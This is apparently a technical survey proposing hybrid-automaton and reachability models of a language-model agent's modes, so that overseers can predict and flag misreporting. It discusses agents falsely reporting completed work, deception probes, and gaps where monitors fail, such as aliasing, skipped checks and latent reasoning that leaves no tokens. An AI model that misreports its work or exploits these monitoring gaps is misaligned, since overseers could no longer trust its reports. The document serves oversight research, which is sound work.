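# Modelling an AI Agent's Behavioural Modes as a Hybrid System for Oversight

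## Background: hybrid systems, reachability and language-model agents

A hybrid system has some quantities that vary smoothly, but it also jumps from one condition to another from time to time. In a car engine, for example, fuel flows continuously while a microprocessor switches the injection between settings. Engineers describe such systems with a mathematical model called a hybrid automaton, which they use to work out which conditions a system can reach. They can check, for instance, that a railway gate always closes before the train arrives.

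The same kind of model might describe an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Such an agent plans for a while, calls tools for a while and then writes up what it did. Inside the language model, large vectors of numbers change with every word. If a hybrid automaton captured this behaviour well enough, the people responsible for the agent could compute in advance whether it can do something they want to prevent, such as reporting work it has not done.

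### Hybrid automata

Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, described a hybrid system as "a discrete program with an analog environment". They modelled it as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many conditions and rules for moving between them, and added variables that evolve continuously. The full definition comes in slightly different notations. The version below follows Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, with an initial set and the word "invariant" taken from Henzinger, in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*. A hybrid automaton consists of:

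- a finite set $Q$ of **modes**;
- **continuous variables** $x$, a vector of $n$ real numbers;
- a **flow** for each mode $q$, a rule $\dot{x} = f_q(x)$ for how the variables change while the mode lasts;
- an **invariant** for each mode, the set of values of $x$ for which the system may stay in that mode;
- a **guard** for each permitted jump from $q$ to $q'$, the set of values of $x$ for which the jump may occur;
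- a **reset** for each jump, a rule that gives the new value of $x$ just after it;
- an **initial set** of states in which a run may start.

The state of the system is the pair $(q, x)$. A run alternates between flowing within a mode and jumping to another. It may jump when a guard is open, and it must jump when the mode's invariant is about to fail. If no guard is open at that point, the run is stuck. Mitchell excludes such automata by assumption, but in a model of an agent a stuck run is a useful warning that the model evidently lacks a transition, since the real agent will carry on.

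Henzinger illustrates the definition with a thermostat. The only continuous variable is the room temperature $x$, and the modes are Off and On. The temperature falls according to $\dot{x} = -0.1x$ in Off and rises according to $\dot{x} = 5 - 0.1x$ in On. The run starts in Off at 20 degrees. The guard from Off to On is $x < 19$ and the invariant of Off is $x \geq 18$, so the heater may come on as soon as the room drops below 19 degrees and must come on at 18. The guard from On to Off is $x > 21$ and the invariant of On is $x \leq 22$.

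Solving the flow in Off gives $x(t) = 20e^{-0.1t}$. The temperature reaches 19 degrees after 0.51 time units and would reach 18 after 1.05, so the first switch happens between those times. Suppose the heater switches on at 18.5 degrees, at $t = 0.78$. The reset leaves the temperature unchanged, and under the flow of On it follows $x(s) = 50 - 31.5e^{-0.1s}$, where $s$ is the time since the switch. It passes 21 degrees at $s = 0.83$ and would reach 22 at $s = 1.18$. Suppose the heater switches off at 21.5 degrees, at $s = 1.00$, which is 1.78 time units from the start. The room then cools from 21.5 degrees and the cycle begins again.

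The automaton does not specify exactly when it switches within those windows, so this one small model represents infinitely many runs. This is deliberate, so that a modeller can reason about the result without knowing exactly when a thermostat will switch.

The thermostat's temperature never changes at a jump, so its resets are trivial. Henzinger's model of a train on a circular track has a nontrivial reset, which changes the variable for the train's distance to a gate. When the train is 100 metres past the gate, this distance jumps from −100 metres to some value between 1,900 and 4,900 metres, because the train is now approaching the gate again and the track is between 2,000 and 5,000 metres long.

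### Forward and backward reachability

Reachability analysis computes where the runs of a system can go. Write $\phi(s; z, u)$ for the state at time $s$ of a run that starts in state $z$, where $u$ stands for everything the automaton leaves open, such as switching times and outside disturbances. The forward reachable set from an initial set $I$ over a time horizon $T$ is

$$R(I, T) = \{\phi(s; z, u) : z \in I,\ 0 \leq s \leq T,\ \text{any } u\}.$$

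The backward reachable tube starts from the other end, with a set $F$ of failure states:

$$B(F, T) = \{z : \phi(s; z, u) \in F \text{ for some } u \text{ and some } s \leq T\}.$$

Mitchell and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) use stricter terms, in which a "set" contains the states at exactly one time and a "tube" contains the states at any time up to that one. The distinction matters because a run can enter the failure states and leave them before the final moment, and an analysis of that moment alone would miss the failure. Both constructions above therefore cover all times up to the horizon.

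One can find the thermostat's forward reachable set by hand. The first cooling phase ends no lower than 18 degrees. Each heating phase starts between 18 and 19 and ends no higher than 22, and each later cooling phase starts between 21 and 22 and ends no lower than 18. So in either mode, the temperatures the room can reach are exactly those from 18 to 22 degrees. This shows, without simulating any runs, that the heater never takes the room above 22.

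If 18.2 degrees or less counts as a failure and we look half a time unit ahead, the backward tube contains every Off state at or below 19.13 degrees, because the room can cool from 19.13 to 18.2 degrees in that time. In On the room is warming, so the tube contains only the On states already at or below 18.2 degrees. An alarm based on this tube would sound at 19 degrees if the heater were off, but not if it were on. A threshold on temperature alone could not distinguish these cases, which is the basic argument for tracking the mode as well as the variables.

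The alarm at 19 degrees would often be false, since the heater may come on straight away. The tube as defined here contains the states from which failure is *possible*, whereas much of the control literature computes a smaller tube of states from which failure is *unavoidable*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a paper on robot safety, defines the tube as the states from which the system is guaranteed to enter the failure set whatever the control strategy. If an engineer can choose when the thermostat's heater comes on, the smaller tube contains only the failure states, because switching the heater on promptly prevents failure from any warmer temperature.

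Real problems usually mix the two. Bansal and colleagues consider two aircraft and define failure as coming within five miles of each other horizontally. One aircraft steers to avoid this, and the analysis treats the other as an adversary that steers to cause it. The tube then contains the states from which the adversary can cause failure despite the best evasive action. An AI agent's overseer, the person or program that checks on it, is in a similar position. The overseer can refuse a tool call or stop the run, but cannot directly control what the language model writes next. A cautious analysis assumes the model's output will be as bad as the automaton permits and relies only on the interventions available to the overseer.

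Mitchell proved that forward and backward analyses agree on whether a system is safe when every input is treated as worst case. They can disagree on whether some choice of input keeps the system safe. The forward analysis may flag a failure state because every input leads there from some starting point, even though each starting point has an input that avoids it. Only the backward tube always correctly shows whether a safe input exists, so it is the natural choice for an overseer who means to intervene.

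Testing is much weaker evidence than either construction. Mitchell notes that simulation is the usual way to disprove safety, since one bad run is enough, whereas a proof has to account for all runs. An agent that fails on one run in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent test runs, but would fail some 10,000 times over a million runs in use. Those figures assume that the tests resemble the tasks the agent meets later. A reachability result covers every run that the automaton allows, including those nobody thought to test.

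However, this result about the automaton carries over to the real system only if the automaton is sound, meaning that every behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the automaton. Exact reachable sets cannot be computed for hybrid automata in general. *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) explains that practical methods therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. This larger set leaves out no reachable state, but it causes more false alarms.

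### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which "Leiden" takes two tokens and each of the other words takes one. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software draws one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different runs.

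Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are the activations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, writes the step from one layer to the next as

$$z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i),$$

so each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives. The quantities are large. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers would produce 480,000 numbers for every token.

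The layers also use a mechanism called attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. Each layer computes a "key" and a "value" vector for each token. At a later token, the layer compares another vector with all the earlier keys and takes a mix of the earlier values, weighted by how well their keys match. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token.

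The cache matters when defining an agent's state because the probability of the next token depends on the whole cache together with the newest token. The activations at one position only partly summarise this information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a single activation vector contains information from earlier tokens in compressed and filtered form, and that combining vectors from across the text recovers signal that no single position retains.

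Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it affects the result. An overseer would look there first because it is readable, but it may not faithfully describe the computation that produced the answer.

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, makes it an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", although *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of "harness". Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are well-known harnesses for programming. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is typical. It sets up the instructions and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far, and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the harness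 delivers it. If the output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. It then shortens the conversation if it has grown too long, and calls the model again.

The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. Its example is a flight-booking agent whose last message reads "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A message that contradicts the outcome is a misreport, but the mismatch alone does not show whether the agent made a mistake or the model already internally represented the claim as false.

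Probes are an attempt to tell such cases apart. To make one, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes, a researcher picks a layer, records the activation vector $z$ for many inputs, and trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from it. For a yes-or-no property a common form is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers have trained probes to read whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive and whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, describes how a diagnostic technique from 2016 turned into a family of safety monitors, which often detect trouble earlier and more cheaply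 than classifiers that read the text. A probe also reduces thousands of numbers to one, and that makes its score a natural candidate for a continuous variable in a hybrid automaton.

### The proposal and its precedents

The proposal models the agent as a hybrid automaton whose modes are kinds of behaviour, with planning, tool use and misreporting as candidates. Its continuous state is a short vector computed from the activations, which changes according to a different rule in each mode. The modeller learns these rules from recorded runs. Guards mark the regions where the agent may switch modes, and resets describe the sudden change in the vector when a tool result arrives or the harness shortens the conversation. Since a language model advances token by token, the flow becomes a step rule, $x_{t+1} = f_q(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$ and $q$ is the mode. Modellers usually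 learn it with a switching dynamical system, in which a hidden regime selects the rule that applies at each step. The modeller then defines misreporting as the failure set, computes the states from which the agent can enter it within, say, the next 50 tokens, and has a monitor check at every token whether the current state is one of them.

If this worked, an overseer could follow a long run as a path through a few named modes instead of reading the whole trace. The backward tube would give a warning while there was still time to act, whereas in the flight example, a comparison with the database catches the false message only after the agent has written it. The forward reachable set would support a claim about all runs, for instance that an agent with these tools and starting instructions cannot get from planning to misreporting without passing through a state that the monitor flags.

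The thermostat's modes are set by its design, and its flow follows from physics. An agent's harness logs when a tool call begins and ends, but no log entry marks the start of a misreport, and nobody has written down the law that governs how the agent's activations change. Researchers have worked on each of the steps separately, but no study appears to have completed all of them for one tool-using agent.

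Hybrid automata were a standard model for autonomous vehicles and robots long before language models. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reported that automata combining decisions with continuous control scaled poorly as the decisions grew more complex. The designs were also hard to understand and reuse, and it was difficult to explain from them why the system had made a given choice. The researchers instead used a separate program to make decisions from an explicit list of beliefs and goals, and checked exhaustively that this program never deliberately chose an option it believed to be unsafe. A language model keeps no such list, and its plans, tool calls and reports all come from the same network, so there is no obvious way to separate its decision-making from the rest of the system.

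The system boundary can also be drawn further out, between the model and its tools. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software it acts on as the system to analyse. They replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and bound the probability of irreversible harm. The bound holds for any language model whose tool calls pass through their filter, because it does not depend on the model's internals. Their abstraction also has no continuous variables, so it is far easier to build than a hybrid automaton of the agent's activations. But it tracks only facts about the environment, so it would miss a false statement in the agent's final report.

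## Choosing the state variables, the time step and the kinds of mode

A reachability computation is correct only if its state has the Markov property, meaning that the current state alone determines the distribution of what comes next. The thermostat has this property, since the mode and the temperature are enough to predict how the room's temperature will change. For an agent, any state small enough to compute with leaves out something that may affect its later behaviour.

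### The exact state

The language model on its own does have an exact state. Pakniyat (2026), in a control-theoretic paper on language models and agents, proved that the key-value cache is one. In these models a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token leaves the existing keys and values unchanged. If $X_n$ is the cache after $n$ tokens and $w$ is the next token, then

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w),$$

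and $X_n$ and $w$ also fix the probabilities for the token after $w$. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes generation the same way, with the cache as the state and the sampled token as the action. Once the token is known the transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from sampling.

The cache's size makes it hard to use as the state. As *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) points out, the cache grows linearly with the number of tokens, whereas a hybrid automaton needs a fixed number of variables. Even GPT-2 small, the model Pakniyat uses as a reference, stores two 768-number vectors per token in each of its 12 layers. This adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the cache for every token, or about 19 million when its 1,024-token context is full.

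The text itself would also serve as a state, because it determines the cache. Pakniyat shows that the text follows a Markov chain with finitely many states if the software drops the oldest tokens whenever the context is full. But GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{4814}$ possible texts.

An agent's next tool result also depends on files and databases outside the model. Two runs can have identical text so far even though a file exists in only one of them. The exact state is therefore the cache, the environment and anything the harness tracks without showing the model, such as a count of remaining steps. Nobody can compute a backward tube over this full state, but it is useful for judging what a smaller state leaves out.

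### Two histories, one vector

The obvious fixed-size candidate for the state is the activation vector at the last token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this vector as a summary of the current step and the cache as the memory. BRT-Align, a reachability method covered in a later section, also uses this vector as its state.

In principle, the last-token vector loses no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token vectors. They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons, and found no two the same. However, the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.62 apart in the final layer and 0.001 apart in the first. A model of the dynamics learned from a few thousand runs will not distinguish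 vectors this close together.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a continuity result for a large class of models, including those with the common rotary position encoding. For any tolerance, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that two prompts of equal length with the same last token give next-token probabilities within that tolerance if they differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens. The proof shows that the last-token vectors stay close at every layer, but it does not give $\delta$ for any particular model.

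Suppose an agent asks its harness to delete a file. The result contains a status, 0 for success or 1 for failure, followed by a long log that is the same in both cases and ends in a line break. The two possible histories are each 2,000 tokens long and differ only in the status token. Let $x$ be the vector at the line break, and suppose it is nearly the same in both histories.

Suppose a researcher has recorded 50 runs in which the deletion succeeded and 50 in which it failed. After a successful deletion, the agent always reports that the file is gone. After a failed one, it falsely reports that the file is gone in 20 runs and admits the failure in 30. The true rates of misreporting are 0 and 40 per cent, but a model that uses only $x$ predicts 20 per cent for every run. An alarm set at 30 per cent would miss all the misreports, while a worst-case analysis would raise an alarm after every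 successful deletion. This problem is called aliasing, and it occurs when two states that need different predictions have the same values of the chosen variables.

The runs can diverge after $x$ because the cache still holds the status token, and attention may retrieve it when the agent starts its report. Even if attention never retrieved it and the agent wrote the same sentence in both runs, that sentence would be true in one and false in the other. Either way, $x$ alone is not enough to make the right prediction.

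The figures in this example are invented, but in a related test, Pasten and colleagues gave models 100 pairs of prompts and asked whether the Python function in each would compile. The prompts in a pair differed by one token, which introduced a syntax error. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct's output changed in 21 per cent of the pairs, and phi-4's changed in none. Larger Gemma 3 models were more sensitive than smaller ones, so the best current models probably do better. Writing a chain of thought may also help. An agent that immediately writes "the deletion failed" spreads the difference over several recent tokens, and in another of the group's tests, changes near the end of the prompt had the most effect.

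*Rep2Text* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It trained a decoder to reconstruct a passage from its last-token vector. A word-matching score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, while the general topic survived much better. So a vector is more likely to preserve the fact that the run involved a deletion than the status code that came back.

### Projections and predicates

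Even one activation vector has thousands of numbers, so modellers usually project it onto fewer dimensions. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) uses 40. Carson and Reisizadeh define leakage as the largest relative change in the state's predicted movement when the state shifts slightly in a direction that the projection discards. If leakage is small, the projected state can be modelled on its own. They assume that it is small, and choose the 40 dimensions partly for how much of the variation they capture. But a direction with little variation could still carry the deletion status.

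A modeller can partly check the Markov property from data. Suppose there are two regimes, each with a 90 per cent chance of continuing at the next step. If only the present regime matters, the chance of being in the same regime two steps later is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. If the figure in the recorded runs is 70 per cent, the regime label is missing relevant information. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check, known as a Chapman-Kolmogorov test, to regimes found in models solving maths and multiple-choice problems. Models trained for reasoning came closer to the expected relation than a comparison with the time order destroyed, and in most runs a chain with one step of memory was preferable to one with two. I would be cautious about this result, because the procedure that assigned the regimes already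 assumed a one-step chain and the problems involved no tools.

The state variables can also be predicates over logs, which don't require activations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent and its surroundings by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, and the transition probabilities come from counting transitions in the logs. In the paper's kitchen example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases.

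Facts about the present can also omit history. One of the traffic rules that Wang and colleagues use requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if the road is clear. The facts "green", "clear" and "moving" do not include how long the car has waited, so Wang and colleagues add a countdown of 100 steps of a tenth of a second each. The countdown has 103 conditions, including "idle" and "violated", and multiplies the number of states accordingly.

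Adding the predicate "the last deletion succeeded" to the state would fix the deletion example. But predicates cover only what the modeller thought to log, and they don't show whether the language model internally represents its claim as false. A sensible compromise is to combine a few predicates with a short vector from the activations, and to add a predicate whenever two histories with different outcomes have the same state.

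### Tokens, sentences and tool calls

Pakniyat separates three clocks in an agent. The fastest counts layers within one token, the next counts tokens, and the slowest counts switches between generating text and running tools. Researchers who study reasoning often add a clock that counts sentences.

A token step is the finest that an overseer is likely to need. It lets the overseer detect a change halfway through a sentence, before a false claim is complete. But most token steps are small and noisy, and a prediction 50 tokens ahead compounds the errors of 50 steps. Carson and Reisizadeh found that the activation vector moves orders of magnitude further between sentences than between tokens, so they modelled sentences. They also discarded sentence steps below a minimum size to get cleaner trajectories. That is reasonable for describing typical reasoning, but risky in a safety analysis, because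 a small step may be the one that crosses into the backward tube.

Harrasse and colleagues also use sentences, splitting the text at punctuation and recording the vector at each sentence's last token. By then, the model has already written any false statement the sentence contains. Code and structured tool calls don't divide naturally into sentences, so modelling a tool-using agent would require another rule for dividing them.

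If each time step is one tool call, the model's steps match the harness log and the moments when an overseer can refuse an action. Wang and colleagues study a household agent on a similar scale, with one state per agent step. However, the model then omits everything that happens between calls. A final report may also be a single step, so the model would show a misreport only after the agent had finished it.

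None of these clocks measures elapsed time. A tool that runs for ten minutes adds no tokens while it runs, so a rule with a deadline needs a separate timer. Some agents also reason without producing tokens. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes agents that alternate between writing text and reasoning in continuous vectors, a latent mode. The latent steps leave no text in the log, so a monitor that counts tokens or sentences would miss them.

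### What "continuous dynamics" can mean

A language model moves in discrete steps, so its state doesn't change continuously over time as a room's temperature does. The space of possible states can still be continuous. *How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) defines a "continuous state machine", which moves one step at a time but has a continuous space of states and a smooth transition rule. The step rule $x_{t+1} = f_q(x_t)$ is continuous in this sense.

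Carson and Reisizadeh go further and treat the vectors at sentence ends as samples from a continuous-time process. This lets them use the mathematics of drift and diffusion, but nothing in the network corresponds to the state halfway between two samples, and the model they fit to data is discrete. Other researchers treat the layers as continuous time. Pakniyat objects that control theorists often confuse this deterministic pass through the layers with the random process that produces successive tokens.

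The choice between continuous and discrete time affects safety proofs. In the continuous thermostat model, the temperature cannot fall below 18 degrees without passing through 18, where the heater must come on. If a discrete version checks the temperature only every half time unit, the heater may stay off at 18.05 degrees, and the room will be at 17.17 by the next check. The proof that the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees then no longer holds. An agent's state can jump over a narrow guard in the same way, so a discrete model needs guards wide enough to catch the largest possible step.

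Because the software draws tokens at random, the step rule also has to include a noise term or return a set of possible successors.

### Four kinds of mode

The word "mode" covers several things in work on agents, and they differ in how anyone can know which mode the agent is in.

**Harness modes** come from the software. Pakniyat's model has two, generating text and running a tool. The guard holds when a tool call appears in the text, and the reset appends the tool's result to the context. The harness controls both transitions, so the log can record them exactly. Pakniyat leaves a full hybrid analysis of agents to future work.

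**Trace modes**, such as planning, searching or reporting, are visible in what the agent writes and does. Someone has to define them and label the trace, and two people may disagree about where planning ends.

**Latent regimes** come from a statistical procedure that groups stretches of activations with similar dynamics. They have no names until a researcher interprets them, and they may not match any activity visible in the trace.

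**Norm-defined modes**, such as deception, depend on a standard that people apply to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues have experts specify which states count as unsafe. For deception, the standard would involve what the agent claims, what is true and what the model internally represents, so the label can change with the world even if the activations stay the same. Probes can be used to detect deception, but their scores can reflect the contexts they were trained on.

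After the failed deletion, the agent might be generating text, reporting, in regime 3 and misreporting, all at once. Each of the first three labels could help predict what comes next. Misreporting may not have dynamics of its own, since an agent that has misread the status may write a false report exactly as it writes a true one. Unless the data show a difference, it is safer to treat misreporting as a failure set, like the temperatures below 18.2 degrees in the thermostat example, than as a mode with its own flow.

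### Agents that change their own controllers

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) classifies agents into five cumulative levels of agency, based on what they may change while running. The agent controls a physical system, called the plant. Four decision variables describe the controller: its parameters $\theta$, the choice $\alpha$ among prepared control strategies, the workflow $c$ that connects its components, and the goal $\zeta$. The agent's memory, tool results and messages from people influence these decisions but do not count as decision variables.

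| Level | What the agent can do while running | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed policy | Follow a fixed control rule | Fixed |
| 2. Adaptation and memory | Update parameters and memory | Time-varying |
| 3. Tool and strategy choice | Choose among prepared strategies | Switched |
| 4. Workflow changes | Rearrange or add components | Hybrid |
| 5. Goal re-planning | Revise the goal and the design | Hybrid, with an evolving design |

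At level 3, choosing a tool or strategy changes the rule that governs the plant without making its state jump, so the system is a switched system. At level 4, the agent might add a component that estimates the plant's position. Its internal variables need starting values, so the state can jump, as in a hybrid automaton with resets. The boundary is not strict. Eslami and Yu elsewhere describe tool calls as a "hybrid interaction", and this description fits a language model's tool calls because their results change its context.

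Switching among strategies that are each stable can still make the whole system unstable if it happens too often. Eslami and Yu track a quantity $V$, called a Lyapunov function, that measures how far the plant is from its target. Within a mode $V$ shrinks at rate $\gamma$, and at a switch it may grow by a factor of up to $\nu$. Adapting the parameters at rate $\rho$ slows the shrinking by $L_\theta\rho$, where $L_\theta$ measures how sensitive $V$ is to the parameters. The plant settles if the average time between switches, $\tau_a$, satisfies

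$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta \rho}.$$

Delay has a similar effect. If the total delay from reasoning, tools and switching is at most $\bar\tau$, and $\beta$ measures its cost, the condition without adaptation is

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - \beta \bar\tau}.$$

Both conditions require the denominator to be positive. In the paper's simulated example, $\gamma = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$ and $\beta = 2.5$. Without adaptation or delay, the switches must be at least 1.30 seconds apart on average, which is close to where the simulation became unstable. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises the minimum to 2.20 seconds, and at about 0.24 seconds the condition can no longer be met. A call to a language model can easily take longer. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates them may still be stable.

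These results do not carry over directly to an agent that edits files and writes reports, because it has no plant that should settle at a target, and stability would not make its reports true. Eslami and Yu include a term for ambiguity in messages from people but set it to zero, and they do not model activations. They also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound for a language model. A modeller can still use their list of decision variables to check whether an agent may choose its tools, start sub-agents or rewrite its own goals, and add a transition to the automaton for each action it may take.

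### Agents as probabilistic automata

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies agents by memory instead. If everything that persists between steps fits in a fixed, finite set of control states, the agent and its environment form a finite probabilistic model. The model is a Markov chain when the tools' behaviour has known probabilities, and a Markov decision process when some of that behaviour is unspecified. Standard software can then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

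Their example is a flight-booking agent. One version stores only a destination, date, budget and confirmation, each with finitely many possible values, so it is a finite automaton. Another can pause a task to do a subtask and then resume the task, with subtasks nested to any depth. This version needs a stack, but many reachability questions about it remain answerable. A version that can write unlimited notes and reread them in any order is as powerful as a general computer, and no algorithm can answer every reachability question about it.

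The classification assumes that an agent has finitely many possible actions and that tool results arrive as symbols from a finite set. Real tools accept arbitrary text, so the modeller has to group arguments and results into categories, for example by treating all invalid inputs as one symbol. The tools may be unpredictable but must be computable. Koohestani and colleagues limit what the controller can store and reuse, but not the tools' computing power.

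They call an abstraction exact if any two situations it merges allow the same set of next moves, but this does not guarantee correct probabilities. The agent can claim success or admit failure whether the deletion succeeded or failed, so an abstraction that ignores the status could pass this test and still predict the wrong rate of misreporting. They also require the finite state to hold everything that influences the agent's decisions, which would rule out such an abstraction. But they acknowledge that the prompt is a form of memory, and it usually contains far more than a small set of control states can record. A coding agent that can save notes to disk and read them back falls outside the finite class unless the harness limits how much the agent can store.

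## Building a mode graph from execution logs

An agent that can write and reread unlimited notes has no exact finite model, but a modeller can still fit a finite graph to its recorded runs. The graph supplies the modes of a hybrid automaton and the permitted jumps between them, but not the guards, flows or resets. An overseer can build it from the harness's logs alone, without access to the model's activations.

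### From messages to states

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build such a graph in four steps:

1. Map each message to an activity, a symbol from a short list. If the message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise it comes from an action tag or a command in the text or, failing that, from the sender and the type of content.
2. Put the resulting sequences into a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a run has its own node.
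3. Merge all nodes that end in the same activity.
4. Drop every transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Suppose a coding agent's logs contain the run *user, search, edit, search, execute*. In the prefix tree, this run has two search nodes, one before the edit and one after. Step 3 merges them, so the path loops from search to edit and back. The tree can only reproduce recorded runs, but the merged graph also permits *user, search, execute* and runs with any number of edits. Without this generalisation, most new runs would not fit the graph.

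The merged graph has a start state and one state per activity, with an arrow from A to B if B ever directly followed A. Process mining, the study of business workflows through their logs, has long used such graphs, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. For SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs, they grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories such as search, edit and submit. Combining these with message types gave 24 activities, which makes 25 states with the start state. Choosing the activities is the modeller's main decision because it determines the states.

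Across twelve public datasets, the graphs have between 7 and 43 states. To measure fit, Cho and colleagues replayed held-out runs and calculated the share of steps for which the graph had an arrow. This share, the replay fitness, was at least 0.997 on every dataset. A graph with a single state that permitted every step would score 1, so they also replayed invalid sequences. On the eight labelled datasets of real runs, the graphs rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled runs. They were worse at detecting missing steps. In the telecom part of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 39 per cent of runs with one activity removed still replayed perfectly. This matters for oversight because an agent that skips a required check produces this kind of run.

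RPNI, a classic algorithm for learning automata, merges nodes only where examples of invalid runs show that it is safe, and agent logs contain no such examples. Cho and colleagues' implementation stayed close to the prefix tree and hit a two-minute time limit, with 59,510 states for SWE-agent. RPNI is therefore a weak baseline for the 2,380-fold reduction they report. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it learns from real runs alone, merging two nodes when what follows them is statistically similar enough. It matched the simpler method's fitness with up to six times as many states.

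Some of Alergia's extra states may be useful, because merging by last activity discards history. SWE-agent returns a command's output as a user message, and the state for user text accounts for half of all visits. In that state, the graph no longer records which command the agent ran. Uncertainty about SWE-agent's next activity is 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two, so the last activity alone does not have the Markov property. For Mind2Web, a web-browsing dataset, the extra step of history made no such difference.

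### Predicting failure from the graph

Replay fitness alone predicts whether a run will succeed about as well as chance. Cho and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one, at about 0.50. They then trained a classifier on measures of how improbable each run's transitions were and on features of each state, such as the number of visits, message length and number of errors. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith, a synthetic coding dataset, to 0.941 on the telecom tasks. It was 0.894 on ATBench, the one dataset that labels runs as safe or unsafe.

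Much of this signal comes from the messages, and the graph contributes indirectly by sorting errors and message lengths by state. In a comparison on SWE-agent with a simpler classifier, per-state features scored 0.813, while features from the activity sequence without a graph scored 0.793. The strongest single feature was whether the run ended by submitting a solution, which is known only at the end. In another test on SWE-agent, the same per-state features scored 0.714 when computed on Alergia's graph and 0.805 on the simpler graph. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger number of states, which leaves fewer visits to each and makes the estimates noisier. Adding a second step of history to the improbability measures also slightly lowered the average AUROC. History that helps predict the next step therefore does not necessarily help predict failure.

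### What positive examples cannot teach

Agent logs contain only positive examples, meaning runs that happened, and no examples of runs the agent could not produce. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that if the possible answers include every finite set of sequences and at least one infinite set, no method that learns only from positive examples is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer, even with unlimited data.

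Logs alone cannot always identify the true automaton. Suppose they contain runs with one, two and three edits before submission. The agent may be able to edit any number of times, or the harness may stop it after three, and finite automata can describe both cases. If a learner guesses that there is no limit and the limit is really three, no future run will reveal the mistake. If it always guesses that the limit is the largest number seen so far and there is no limit, it will keep changing its answer forever.

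Cho and colleagues accordingly claim to recover only the graph of adjacent pairs in the logs. They also calculate how many runs this takes. If there are $r$ transitions and each occurs in at least a fraction $p$ of runs, then

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs will include all of them with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 693 runs.

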